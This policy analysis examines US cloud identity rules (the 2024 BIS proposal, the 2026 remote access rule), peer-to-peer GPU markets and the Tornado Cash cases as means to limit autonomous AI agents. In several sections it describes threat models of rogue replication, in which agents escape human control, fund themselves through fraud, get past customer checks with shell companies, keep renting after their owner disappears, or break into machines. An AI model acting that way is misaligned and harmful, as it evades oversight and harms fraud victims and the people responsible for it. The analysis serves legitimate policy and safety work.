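The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and proposals as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, defines a US IaaS provider as any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product. This includes American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. There is no minimum size, so a two-person hosting business would need a written Customer Identification Program (CIP) just as Amazon would, though its program could be simpler. A company that only resells another provider's machines could adopt that provider's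 program.

The definition of an IaaS product is equally broad. Besides free trials, it covers virtual servers that share a physical machine, whole machines rented to one customer, and services where the provider does some of the maintenance. It would cover a $5 server that runs an agent's control program as clearly as a machine with eight GPUs. It is less clear how the definitions apply to a GPU marketplace, where the company that runs the website may own none of the machines.

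Before opening an account, the provider would have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. Here a beneficial owner is someone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. If the customer and these owners are all US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. If an American company has a foreign beneficial owner, the provider would have to identify that owner.

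A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would affect everyone at sign-up. The proposal is vaguest about how to do this sorting. It requires "reasonable due diligence" when someone claims to be a US person but names no document or test. If a company accepted an American billing address and phone number as proof, most customers would notice no change, and anyone who falsely claimed to be American would escape the rest of the rule. If the company asked everyone for a passport, Americans would go through the same check as foreigners under a rule not meant to apply to them.

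### What the seller would collect and verify

The provider would have to collect a name, an address, an email address, a phone number, the means and source of payment, and the locations where the customer will use the product from each foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner. Payment details can be a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address. The provider would also have to record the IP addresses from which anyone uses or manages the account, with dates and times. The table compares these requirements with the minimum that American banks collect and with India's rules for cloud companies.

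| | American banks | 2024 US proposal | India's 2022 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity | All customers | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | All customers |
| Government identification number | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Date of birth | Required for individuals | Not listed | Not listed |
| Internet addresses | Not part of the minimum | Required, with times of use | Required |
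| Purpose of the account | Not part of the minimum | Not listed | Required |
| How long the seller keeps the records | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or anyone last uses it | Five years after the customer leaves |

The proposed list would help an investigator work back from an attack, because it includes payments and internet addresses. It is weaker evidence of who somebody is, because it lacks a government number or a date of birth. A provider may therefore struggle to tell apart two people with the same name, and the list alone would not satisfy even the lowest level of identity proofing in the NIST guidelines.

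The provider would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was, the same standard that banks follow. One provider might ask for a passport and a live face check while another only searched a database, and the proposal doesn't specify which would be enough. The simulated check that AI models failed in AISI's 2025 test is only one kind that a provider might choose.

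When verification fails, the provider would follow its own written procedures. These would have to describe when it won't open an account, when it will close one, and what a customer may do in the meantime, such as use the account with restricted permissions or under closer monitoring. An unidentified customer could therefore be renting a machine while the provider is still checking. Each year the provider would report to the department how many foreign customers it had not verified and the date it would end each one's access, and explain how it would keep customers who failed verification from opening new accounts.

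Breaking the rule could cost a provider $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Deliberate violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Bank of Boston's penalty made other banks report more, so fines might work on cloud companies too if the department enforced them.

### Resellers, exemptions and bans

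The proposal covers the foreign resellers that Mayer Brown described. An American provider would have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers had a written CIP, and give the department a copy within ten days if asked. If the provider found that a reseller was not following its CIP and had not fixed the problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The rule would apply directly to American resellers because they are providers themselves.

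This makes large cloud companies inspectors of many small firms. They would have some leverage, because losing its supplier would put a reseller out of business. But the experiments on shell companies found that many small firms did not follow identification rules, and that some became less careful when a customer offered extra money. A reseller's written program would not be enough to show that the reseller follows it.

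The Secretary of Commerce could also exempt a provider from the identification requirements if it ran an approved program to detect and prevent abuse. The provider would draw up a list of warning signs, such as suspicious identity details, unusual account activity or complaints from victims. When it saw one, it could contact the customer, restrict how they pay, suspend the account or notify the police. The department would also consider whether the provider cooperates with investigators and shares information about abuse with other companies.

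Large cloud companies already look for abuse and could probably obtain the exemption more easily than small ones. If they did, the identity checks would apply mainly to smaller providers. This might be acceptable where agents are concerned, because a valid identity does not reveal an agent that is misbehaving on somebody's genuine account, while a program that looks for unusual activity could detect it. But these programs would look for "malicious cyber-enabled activities", so they would not detect a harmless agent that has lost its owner and pays its bills.

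Finally, the Secretary could forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a whole country, if there were reasonable grounds to think they were using American computers for cyberattacks. The Secretary would first have to weigh the cost to American providers and the harm to legitimate business. Providers would not have to act until 180 days after the decision, and the decision would lapse after 365 days unless the department extended it, so a ban that wasn't extended would bind providers for about six months. This process is slow, given that a person can switch servers in minutes, and it gives the department no power over a customer whose identity it doesn't know.

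### Reports on training large models

The last part of the proposal would require a provider to tell the department within 15 days if it knew that a foreign person was using its machines to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider would report who the customer was, how much computing the training would use, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected the model's parameters from theft. BIS would set the technical conditions separately.

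The dangers this part lists include an AI model that can evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. This is the closest the proposal comes to addressing an AI system that acts against people's wishes, but it concerns the model's training, not what the model later does on a rented machine. An agent that downloads a finished open-weight model and runs it isn't training anything, so the provider wouldn't have to report it. If a hidden operator retrained such a model to restore dangerous skills, that might be covered, because the proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data. But the provider would have to know about the retraining, and the model would have to meet the technical conditions.

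### Where the proposal stands

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. AGORA, whose copy of the text dates from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. A proposed rule is not binding, so cloud companies do not break it when they open accounts for foreigners based on a phone number and a card.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department still intends to finish the customer identification rule it proposed in 2024. The department's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), announced in August, groups rules by stage and has a group for long-term actions, so a place on the agenda would not mean that a final rule was near.

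President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. The department therefore still has an instruction to propose identity checks for foreign customers, and IEEPA still gives it the authority to do so. The revoked order had called for the reports on training and the checks by foreign resellers. The department could try to justify both under the 2021 order or a new one, and dropping the reseller checks would leave an obvious gap. The identity check when a foreigner opens an account, which is the part that matters for agents, is the most likely to survive.

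### Objections to the proposal

The companies that would have to run the checks objected. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm a wide range of internet companies, privacy-conscious users around the world, and ultimately American national security.

Cost is a strong objection to identity checks for cheap servers but a weak one for GPUs. If a manual check takes an employee 15 minutes at $40 an hour, it costs $10. That is two months' revenue from a customer with a $5-a-month server, but less than 1% of what a customer pays to rent one H100 for a month at $2 an hour. A small hosting company would also have to write a customer identification program, certify it every year and answer for its resellers. A rule limited to GPUs would be easier to defend on cost, but it would miss agents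 that don't rent them.

American providers could also lose customers, because a foreigner who dislikes handing over personal details can rent from a company in Europe or Asia that the rule doesn't cover. If enough people did so, American investigators might end up with fewer records than before, which could harm national security. India's experience suggests a smaller loss, since its stricter rules drove out VPN companies but not the large cloud companies. However, India's rules apply to anyone who sells computing there, so customers in India have fewer alternatives than foreign customers of American providers.

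The department's reply is partly in the proposal itself, which lets providers match their programs to their size and risks and makes an exemption available. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department also used many of the comments on its 2021 notice to align the rule with how the industry understands its own products. This would help with the definitions but not with competitors abroad, which only similar rules in other countries could address.

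The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, objected on privacy grounds, citing the Stored Communications Act and the retention of data. The Act, passed in 1986, bars companies that store or process data for the public from giving customer records to the government unless an exception applies. Investigators usually need a subpoena, a formal legal demand, to get basic records such as a name, an address and payment details. The proposal would require providers to collect much the same records and keep them in case an investigator asks for them.

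The proposal conflicts most with the Act in its section on training, under which a provider would send the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses directly to the department without a subpoena. Under the ordinary identity checks, providers would keep the records themselves, restrict access to them, and give the department mainly descriptions and totals. A supporter can argue that investigators would still have to go through the usual legal process, and would find better records when they did. The revocation of Biden's order has weakened the training section, which was the part of the proposal most exposed to this objection.

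Keeping login records still poses a privacy risk. For two years after a foreign customer leaves, a provider would hold a record of when and where the customer had logged in. Anyone who stole these records would learn a good deal about journalists and dissidents, among others. The proposal requires safeguards such as encryption, but not collecting the data would avoid the risk. The benefit of keeping the records also depends on how many attackers give details that can be traced back to them.

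### What the 2026 remote access rule restricts

While the identity proposal stalled, the government approached rented computing through its controls on chips. American law already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to companies based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of these chips, and that data centres there rented them to Chinese customers who could not buy them. This appeared to be legal, because the rules covered shipping chips and did not clearly cover renting time on them.

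To stop this, BIS published an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment until 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule aims to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

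The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts.

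TPP measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number.

An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s,

which matches the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. At $2 an hour each, 750 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month.

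Eight H100s are about 1% of the threshold, and the 32 that Hyperstack used for one copy of Kimi K3 are about 4%, so 23 such copies would stay below it. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all the listed companies have at one data centre, or at several that share work as a single system. If 94 Chinese companies each rented eight H100s at the same data centre, it would be over the limit. An agent working for one of them would add about 1% to the total, like any other user.

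WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and the new rule formally removes it.

The restriction can also apply to chips already in a data centre. If the operator starts renting them to listed companies and goes over the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator played no part in importing them. Data centres that were already over the threshold when the rule came out had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, is exempt if the supplier reports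 it.

The 2026 rule seems not to cover data centres in the United States. WilmerHale describes a licence for sending chips to a foreign country, and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a control on the operators of data centres outside the United States. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Virginia would fall under the 2024 proposal, which has not been finalised.

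### What a data centre has to know about its customers

The 2026 rule creates a customer check indirectly. The supplier of the chips needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. The supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

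According to Holland & Knight and WilmerHale, if a data centre can't or won't answer its supplier, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the restricted use. But National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls silence a red flag that the supplier has to resolve before going ahead. Either way, a data centre that can't say who its customers are may have trouble buying its next shipment of chips. This could do more than a fine to make data centres identify their customers, because the supplier applies the pressure before the sale and without an inspection.

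The Bureau of Industry and Security had already used know-your-customer (KYC) checks in this way. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on selling certain chips to China, made the buyer's checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for a licence.

The 2026 remote access rule also depends on whom a customer serves. Holland & Knight reports that BIS counts a customer from an unlisted country if it trains AI models for a listed company or provides models to one. An inference service in Europe that sells output to Chinese firms might therefore have to tell its data centre about them. Under the 2024 proposal, the service would probably be an ordinary customer, and nobody would have to identify its users.

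The effect on small renters depends on the size of the data centre. One with fewer than 750 H100s, or the equivalent, can't exceed the threshold whoever rents them, unless it is linked to others, so this rule gives it little reason to ask small customers anything. A large data centre needs to know which customers count towards the limit, but it might not have to identify all the small ones. It could be confident of staying under the limit if it counted every unidentified customer as coming from a listed country and kept the total below 750 H100s. Nobody seems to know yet whether BIS would accept this.

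### The dispute over legal authority

BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the seller does not ship hardware, software or technology to the customer. WilmerHale notes that the new rule departs from this widely cited guidance. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit authority over access to AI chips through cloud services. The bill had some bipartisan support but did not become law. Critics can ask why BIS supported the bill if existing law already gave it this authority.

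BIS sees the rule as an extension of existing controls. It mostly applies to hardware, since a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre that will use them in a forbidden way, and export law has long restricted goods by end use. This argument is reasonable for new shipments but weaker when the chips have been in the same building for years and only the users change. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition an existing data centre would break by operating without the new licence. A court could therefore uphold the control on shipments and strike down the duty on existing data centres, though no court seems to have ruled yet.

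BIS also claims that some of this was already illegal. It says an earlier restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already applied when such a company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Companies that relied on the older guidance have good reason to challenge them.

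If a court accepts that BIS can control renting through the chips, the government could later lower the threshold or add other kinds of customers without a new law from Congress. If not, a rule on small renters would need either a new law or IEEPA, which requires a foreign interest in the account.

### Applying the rules to an agent

Under both rules, a seller's duties depend on where the customer is from, but an AI agent has no nationality. It may run on a server in Finland, use a Chinese company's model and work for a person in Brazil. The 2024 proposal defines a customer as an individual or entity that signs a contract with the provider, and an individual as a natural person. Software is neither an individual nor an entity, so the nationality of the person or company behind it is the one that counts. The model's origin doesn't matter under the 2026 rule either. Using Moonshot AI's Kimi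 K3.1 Pro doesn't make an agent a Chinese customer, although Moonshot AI would count as one if it rented chips in Malaysia.

If an American lends an account to an agent, neither rule requires the seller to do more than confirm that the customer is a US person. If the responsible person is in Germany, the 2024 proposal would require an American provider to verify that person once and keep records, after which the agent could keep ordering machines. The records might still help if the agent did damage. They would include the internet address each order came from, so an investigator could see that the orders came from a server and not the owner's home, and would have a verified name to contact. The 2026 rule would matter only if the account belonged to a listed company, and even then a few GPUs would rarely determine whether a data centre needed a licence.

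The proposal would make it harder for operators to stay hidden, because they would need an identity that could pass verification and providers would have to check who owns a company, which an ordinary cloud sign-up doesn't do. Its weak point is that it sorts customers by nationality. An operator who falsely claims to be American would face only the checks the provider thinks reasonable, while one who admits to being foreign would go through the whole program. The proposal would therefore work best if providers checked Americans nearly as carefully as foreigners, but its legal basis does not clearly allow the government to require that.

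The 2026 rule would affect a hidden operator mainly by prompting foreign data centres to find out more about their customers. Law firms describe the rule as applying to companies, so a private individual in a listed country who rents one machine may not be covered.

An agent with no owner that tried to open an account with an American provider could not truthfully answer the first question, whether the customer is a US person. A provider that followed the 2024 proposal strictly would turn the agent away, because it could not form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. This is the only case in which the proposal would directly stop an agent from renting, and it applies only if the agent does not use somebody else's identity and the provider is American or a foreign reseller of an American provider.

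An ownerless agent is in a better position if it already has an account. The provider verified the owner when the account opened, and the owner's death or loss of interest doesn't change the record. The proposal calls for "periodic continued verification" of customers' information, which could reveal that the owner no longer responds. But it sets no interval, and the requirement applies only to accounts in which a foreigner has an interest. Under the proposal, an abandoned agent on an American's account could keep renting as long as someone's card or the agent's own money paid the bill.

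## Whether identity rules can reach peer-to-peer GPU markets

The 2024 proposed rule would require whoever offers computing power to a foreign customer to check that customer's identity. When the customer rents from AWS, that is clearly AWS's job. On a GPU marketplace, the website, the machine and the software can belong to different people in different countries, so lawmakers would have to decide who is responsible. The hardest case is a market like Akash, where a renter can place an order without dealing with any company.

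### Who could run the check

Marketplaces are easiest to regulate when one company runs the accounts. Vast.ai and io.net can already refuse a renter on behalf of all their hosts, who know much less about the renters. i2Coalition, the trade association that opposed the 2024 proposal, objected that the proposal's definition of a provider "ignores market realities on customer information access", meaning that the business required to check identities may not be the one that knows the customer. A rule for company-run marketplaces could avoid this problem by placing the duty on the company instead of the hosts.

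Akash has no company responsible for checking the identity of renters who pay from a wallet. Overclock Labs, which owns Akash's web domains, would probably be responsible for a passport check on the Console, the website for customers who pay by card, but anyone who objected could pay from a wallet instead.

A host on Akash can choose to accept only wallets it has whitelisted, but a small host has no staff to find out who controls a wallet.

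The developers could also write the check into the network, so that it accepts orders only from wallets with a credential from an approved checker and no host can skip the check. Akash Network's plan for verifying hosts already outlines most of the necessary parts. Akash's developer, Overclock Labs, could not make this change alone, because upgrades need a vote by AKT holders, who gain when more people rent. Opponents who lost the vote could copy the software and start a network without the check, but they would have to persuade hosts to join it.

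### Three sellers under the 2024 proposal

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, the provider has to be a "United States person" that offers an IaaS product, and the product has to be American, meaning that a US person owns it or that it operates in the United States.

Vast.ai, a Delaware company, passes the first test. Any argument that it only introduces renters to hosts looks weak, because renters have their contract with Vast.ai and pay it. The second test is harder to apply when the host and the host's machine are both in Poland. If the machine is the product, it isn't American, and Vast.ai would not have to identify a foreigner who rented it. If the product is Vast.ai's own service, the rule covers every rental on the site. The Bureau would probably prefer the second reading, since it calls its definition "expansive" and extends it even to services that speed up the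 delivery of web pages. i2Coalition argues in its comments that the definition has no coherent scope.

An American marketplace could also move its overseas customers and machines to a subsidiary in Ireland, for example, because the proposal covers the foreign branches of American companies but not their foreign subsidiaries. A foreign marketplace isn't exempt just because it registered abroad. The definition includes "any person located within the United States", and the law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* says this may cover many non-US companies with operations in the country.

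Suppose a student in Ohio rents out one GPU on Akash. The student is a US person, the machine is in the United States, and renters can run their own software on it. The rule has no minimum size, so read literally, it would require the student to write a Customer Identification Program and certify it to the Commerce Department every year.

The student might have one defence, that the lease isn't an "account". The duties apply to accounts, which the proposal defines as formal business relationships in which someone records transaction details. Akash's blockchain records every lease, but a lease that two programs agreed in a couple of minutes may not be a formal relationship. No court has decided this, since the rule isn't in force.

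The Bureau doesn't seem to have had such sellers in mind. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, and it based the higher number on industries that resell IaaS. Its cost estimates assume that each firm has an operations manager and a lawyer:

| Task | Estimated cost to one firm |
|---|---|
| Writing the program | $9,440, once |
| Updating it | At least $4,872 a year |
| Certifying it to the department | At least $1,729 a year |
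| Checking one new customer | $39 |

At an illustrative rate of 40 cents an hour, the student's card would earn $3,504 in a year of continuous rental, while updating and certifying the program would cost $6,601. The $39 check is nearly eight times Akash's minimum deposit of about $5. The student would stop renting to strangers or, if unaware of the rule, break it.

The proposal allows the Secretary of Commerce to exempt particular providers and types of account, which could include the student, but it ties exemptions to good security practices. If the department exempted small hosts, an agent could avoid identity checks by renting from them.

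Someone in Poland who owns a machine there and rents it out on Akash is neither a US person nor the seller of an American product, so the proposal doesn't apply. The 2026 remote access rule also gives such a host little reason to ask renters who they are, since it starts at the equivalent of 750 H100s. Both hosts see the same orders, so if the student in Ohio has to identify a foreign renter before bidding and the host in Poland doesn't, the host in Poland will get the business.

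### The Tornado Cash precedent

The US government has already tried to control Tornado Cash, a software service that runs without an operator. This "mixer" on the Ethereum blockchain pools cryptocurrency from many users and lets each withdraw the same amount to a new address, which hides where the money came from. Its core consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, and the developers gave up the ability to change some of them.

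The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026), the authorities say criminals have laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, and trace much of that to the North Korean hacking group Lazarus.

Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions relied on the power to block property in which foreigners have an interest under IEEPA, the law that also supports the 2024 proposal. The court held that smart contracts nobody can change are not property, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial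 Is Not Over Yet* (2026), and has since told Congress that mixers can serve legitimate financial privacy purposes.

This gives Akash less protection than it might seem. AKT holders can vote to change Akash's software, so the court's reasoning about unchangeable contracts doesn't clearly apply. More importantly, the software only matches renters with hosts and handles payments, while the agent runs on a GPU that somebody owns, houses and powers. Sanctions could not switch off the Tornado Cash contracts because thousands of computers run Ethereum and any of them can process a transaction, but a rented container runs on one host's machine. The host can stop it, so a government that can find the host doesn't need power over the software to shut down the agent.

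The government also prosecuted the people behind Tornado Cash. Authorities arrested Roman Storm, one of its three founders, in August 2023. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions.

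On 9 April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard arguments on Storm's request for an acquittal. In response to her questions, the prosecutor said that merely creating Tornado Cash was not a crime but suggested that maintaining it could be. Prosecutors stressed that Storm kept updating the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. His lawyers cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* to argue that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent. The judge did not rule that day. Prosecutors had already asked to retry Storm on the two open charges in October 2026.

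The Justice Department has sent mixed signals. After the 2025 verdict, department official Matthew Galeotti said that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime and that the department would no longer bring new cases over truly decentralised protocols that only automate transactions between users. Federal prosecutors in New York continued the Storm case anyway. A Dutch court took a harder line in May 2024, when it sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for laundering $2.2 billion and described Tornado Cash as a tool meant for criminals.

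Storm's case is only loosely comparable to Akash's. Akash's developers also maintain their software, and its Console takes customers' money. But the jury convicted Storm under a licensing law for businesses that move money, and nobody in the United States needs a licence to rent out a computer. Prosecutors also argue that he knew of large-scale criminal use, and there seems to be no comparable evidence about Akash. Prosecution is also a poor way to create identity checks, because it punishes a few people years later without telling other developers what to build. Fear of prosecution might persuade some developers to add checks, but others might give up all control of their software to resemble the protocols that Galeotti said the department would leave alone.

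The case bears on who identity rules can reach because Tornado Cash, though built on contracts that run by themselves, still bought services from an ordinary company. Prosecutors pointed to that company, a cloud service that banked in Manhattan, to justify holding the trial in New York, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* (2026). Storm's lawyers replied that paying for such a service doesn't amount to aiding a crime.

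### One careless seller is enough

Suppose that n sellers each refuse an agent with probability p, and that their decisions are independent. Then

probability that all refuse = pⁿ.

If 100 sellers each refuse an agent 99% of the time, the chance that all of them refuse it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that tried every seller would therefore have a 63% chance of getting a machine. To cut that chance to 5%, each seller could wrongly accept the agent only about once in 1,950 attempts. With only ten sellers who each refuse 99% of the time, the agent's chance would be about 10%.

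Real sellers' decisions are not independent. Several may buy identity checks from the same company, so a forged document will probably pass at all of them or fail at all of them. Sellers can also warn each other about customers they have refused, as Egan and Heim proposed. Both effects make 100 sellers behave more like ten independent ones.

A seller that checks nothing has a p of zero, so the probability that all sellers refuse is also zero, however strict the others are. If AWS raised its refusal rate from 99% to 99.9%, an agent with cryptocurrency could still rent on Akash. Judged by refusal alone, strict checks at the large cloud companies achieve nothing against such an agent while one permissionless market stays open.

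### How many GPUs the unchecked markets have

The usual reply is that an agent can use only as much computing power as unchecked sellers have. If a copy of Kimi K3 needs eight GPUs, 10,000 GPUs can run at most 1,250 copies. But it is hard to find out how many GPUs these sellers have.

Peer-to-peer GPU networks tend to advertise large device counts. io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but according to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, that total includes old registrations and fake devices that flooded the network in a 2024 attack. Only about 2,000 to 7,000 devices are active on a typical day, depending on how one counts. Wu warns that no independent body monitors such figures. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to the crypto industry, puts io.net's marketplace at about 30,000 GPUs.

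Akash's revenue gives a rough check on its size. Wu reports about $1 million in lease revenue for the first quarter of 2025, and BlockEden.xyz says an H100 costs $1.20 to $1.80 an hour on Akash. At $1.50, that revenue would pay for about 667,000 GPU-hours, or some 310 H100s running continuously for 90 days. This indicates scale more than the number of machines, because some of the money went on cheaper cards and ordinary processors.

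| Estimate | GPUs | Most copies of Kimi K3, at eight GPUs each |
|---|---|---|
| io.net, registered devices | 327,000 | 40,875 |
| io.net, marketplace according to BlockEden.xyz | 30,000 | 3,750 |
| io.net, active on a typical day | 2,000 to 7,000 | 250 to 875 |
| Akash, in use in early 2025, from revenue | About 310 | 38 |

Even the lower rows are generous for a model of this size. They assume that every GPU is one of the latest and sits in a machine with seven others. Many devices on these networks are single cards in different buildings, which can't run one copy of the model together. In early 2026 more than 70 independent operators trained a 72-billion-parameter model together, according to Wu. But machines can train separately and combine their results occasionally, while running a model split across several machines requires passing data between them for every token.

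The figures for Akash may also be out of date. BlockEden.xyz says use grew by 428% in a year and that customers occupied more than 80% of capacity at the start of 2026. If that growth applied to the 310 GPUs, about 1,600 would now be in use and about 400 idle, enough for 50 copies of Kimi K3. A fivefold increase is probably too high, since Wu reports that Akash's revenue in dollars fell after the first quarter of 2025, though partly because the price of AKT fell. Akash also plans to acquire about 7,200 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, which would make these estimates obsolete, but a government could identify the buyer, supplier and data centre involved in a purchase of that size.

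In April 2026, Render, another network, took in roughly 60,000 GPUs from the Salad Network and expanded into AI inference, according to BlockEden.xyz. If anonymous renters could run any software on those GPUs, they would far outnumber the other GPUs open to such renters. Aethir advertises more than 435,000 GPU containers, but it sells to large companies through contracts and account managers, so it should know its customers.

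Two facts weaken the argument that peer-to-peer markets are too small to host many agents. Qwen3.8-27B needs one GPU, so io.net's active devices alone could hold thousands of copies. One copy can also serve many agents. If each copy of Kimi K3 served 50, for example, 250 copies would be enough for 12,500 agents.

The supply of machines also depends on what hosts earn. On some networks, they earn more from newly issued tokens than from customers. Wu cites an estimate that Chutes, the leading part of the Bittensor network, pays out 20 to 40 times more in tokens than it takes in from customers. If token prices fell, many hosts might leave. If agents started paying well, more owners would offer their machines, and agents could outbid other renters when leases ended.

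A rule for companies could still limit the scale of unidentified renting. io.net is in the table only because it could be renting to people it hasn't identified. If the law required companies that run accounts to check their customers' identities, the unchecked market would shrink to networks like Akash, with perhaps a few hundred to two thousand GPUs. One agent could still rent there, but there wouldn't be enough GPUs for a thousand agents to each run their own copy of a large model.

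### Whether limited supply would hold agents back

METR, one of the two organisations that reviewed the July attack on Hugging Face, published an analysis in November 2024 of "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control earn money, buy computing power and multiply. It found no decisive barrier to this on a large scale. METR thought agents might earn enough from online fraud. Although they would lack a legal identity, it expected they could probably get past basic customer checks with shell companies, or buy gaming GPUs in ordinary shops.

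The experiments with firms that sell shell companies support METR on the first point. Buying GPUs from shops is slower than renting them, because a person has to accept the delivery, plug the machine in and pay for electricity, and the police can find that person. A fraud operation big enough to pay for thousands of GPUs would also have many victims, who would complain to banks and the police. On Akash, a public ledger would record the operation's payments for computing. So the population of agents that METR worried about would be easier to notice as it grew, though a single agent might go unnoticed for a long time.

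Money probably limits agents sooner than the supply of GPUs does. Seven thousand GPUs at $1.50 an hour cost about $7.6 million a month, while the agent that published 2,000 blog posts earned about $200 a week. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* (2026), an essay about agents that pay for their own computing, calls that cost the only intrinsic limit on how far they can multiply. It still predicts that such agents will appear whatever governments do, and reports that some well-funded people have said they intend to release them. An agent with a rich sponsor would not need to earn anything at first, and the sponsor could pass an identity check on its behalf.

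BlockEden.xyz makes the crypto industry's case that only decentralised computing can serve millions of agents without waiting for AWS to approve accounts and quotas. The supply figures don't support this for agents that run their own large models. Supply is less of an obstacle for agents that share a model, but those agents could buy output from an inference service instead of renting GPUs.

### Displacement abroad and the cost to lawful users

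When the Commerce Department first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents warned that foreign customers would move to companies based abroad, and others warned that malicious hackers had the skill to avoid any identity check. Most of those who commented on verification still supported checking all customers.

A renter who moves from AWS to a European company has to open a new account and set up the machines again. On a peer-to-peer market such as Akash, switching to a foreign host takes no effort, because the same order goes to hosts in every country and a foreign host's bid replaces the American one. An American identity rule for hosts would therefore cost American hosts money without keeping many agents off the network.

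Rules in several countries would do more than rules in one. According to Wu, most machines on these networks are in OECD countries, and a common rule there would cover most of the supply, though not every host. International rules would therefore be better at limiting the number of unsupervised agents than at excluding them entirely, because exclusion requires every seller to refuse them, while a limit requires only most sellers to do so.

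Lawful renters use these markets mainly for their low prices. BlockEden.xyz puts the price of an H100 at $1.20 to $1.80 an hour on Akash and $4.50 to $5.50 on AWS. The company has an interest in the crypto market, and H100s rent elsewhere for about $2 an hour, so the real saving may be smaller. Wu sees a possible benefit for researchers and for institutions in poorer countries that can't get GPUs any other way, though most of the machines are in rich countries, and slow connections reduce the benefit.

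Many of these customers would not mind showing a card or a passport, judging by how many of Akash's Console users paid by card. People without a bank card or acceptable documents would lose access, as would people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Hosts would lose more, because a $39 check makes short rentals uneconomic.

*On the Loose* raises a different objection, that shutting every self-supporting agent out of the legitimate economy pushes them towards crime, much as drug prohibition did with the drug trade. An agent that can't rent a machine might break into one, and agents have become much better at that. But the essay also predicts that many agents will turn to crime because it pays well, whether or not they can rent. Letting agents rent anonymously would give the criminal ones a cheaper place to run.

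The essay suggests as a compromise that anonymous speech should remain possible online, but an anonymous AWS account with large-scale computing resources probably should not. On Akash, a limit for each customer wouldn't work, since one person or program can create any number of wallets, but a limit based on the machine might. Servers with eight of the latest GPUs have few owners, who have spent a great deal of money on them and whose suppliers know where the hardware went. A rule could require these owners to identify their renters on any marketplace, without affecting the student in Ohio.

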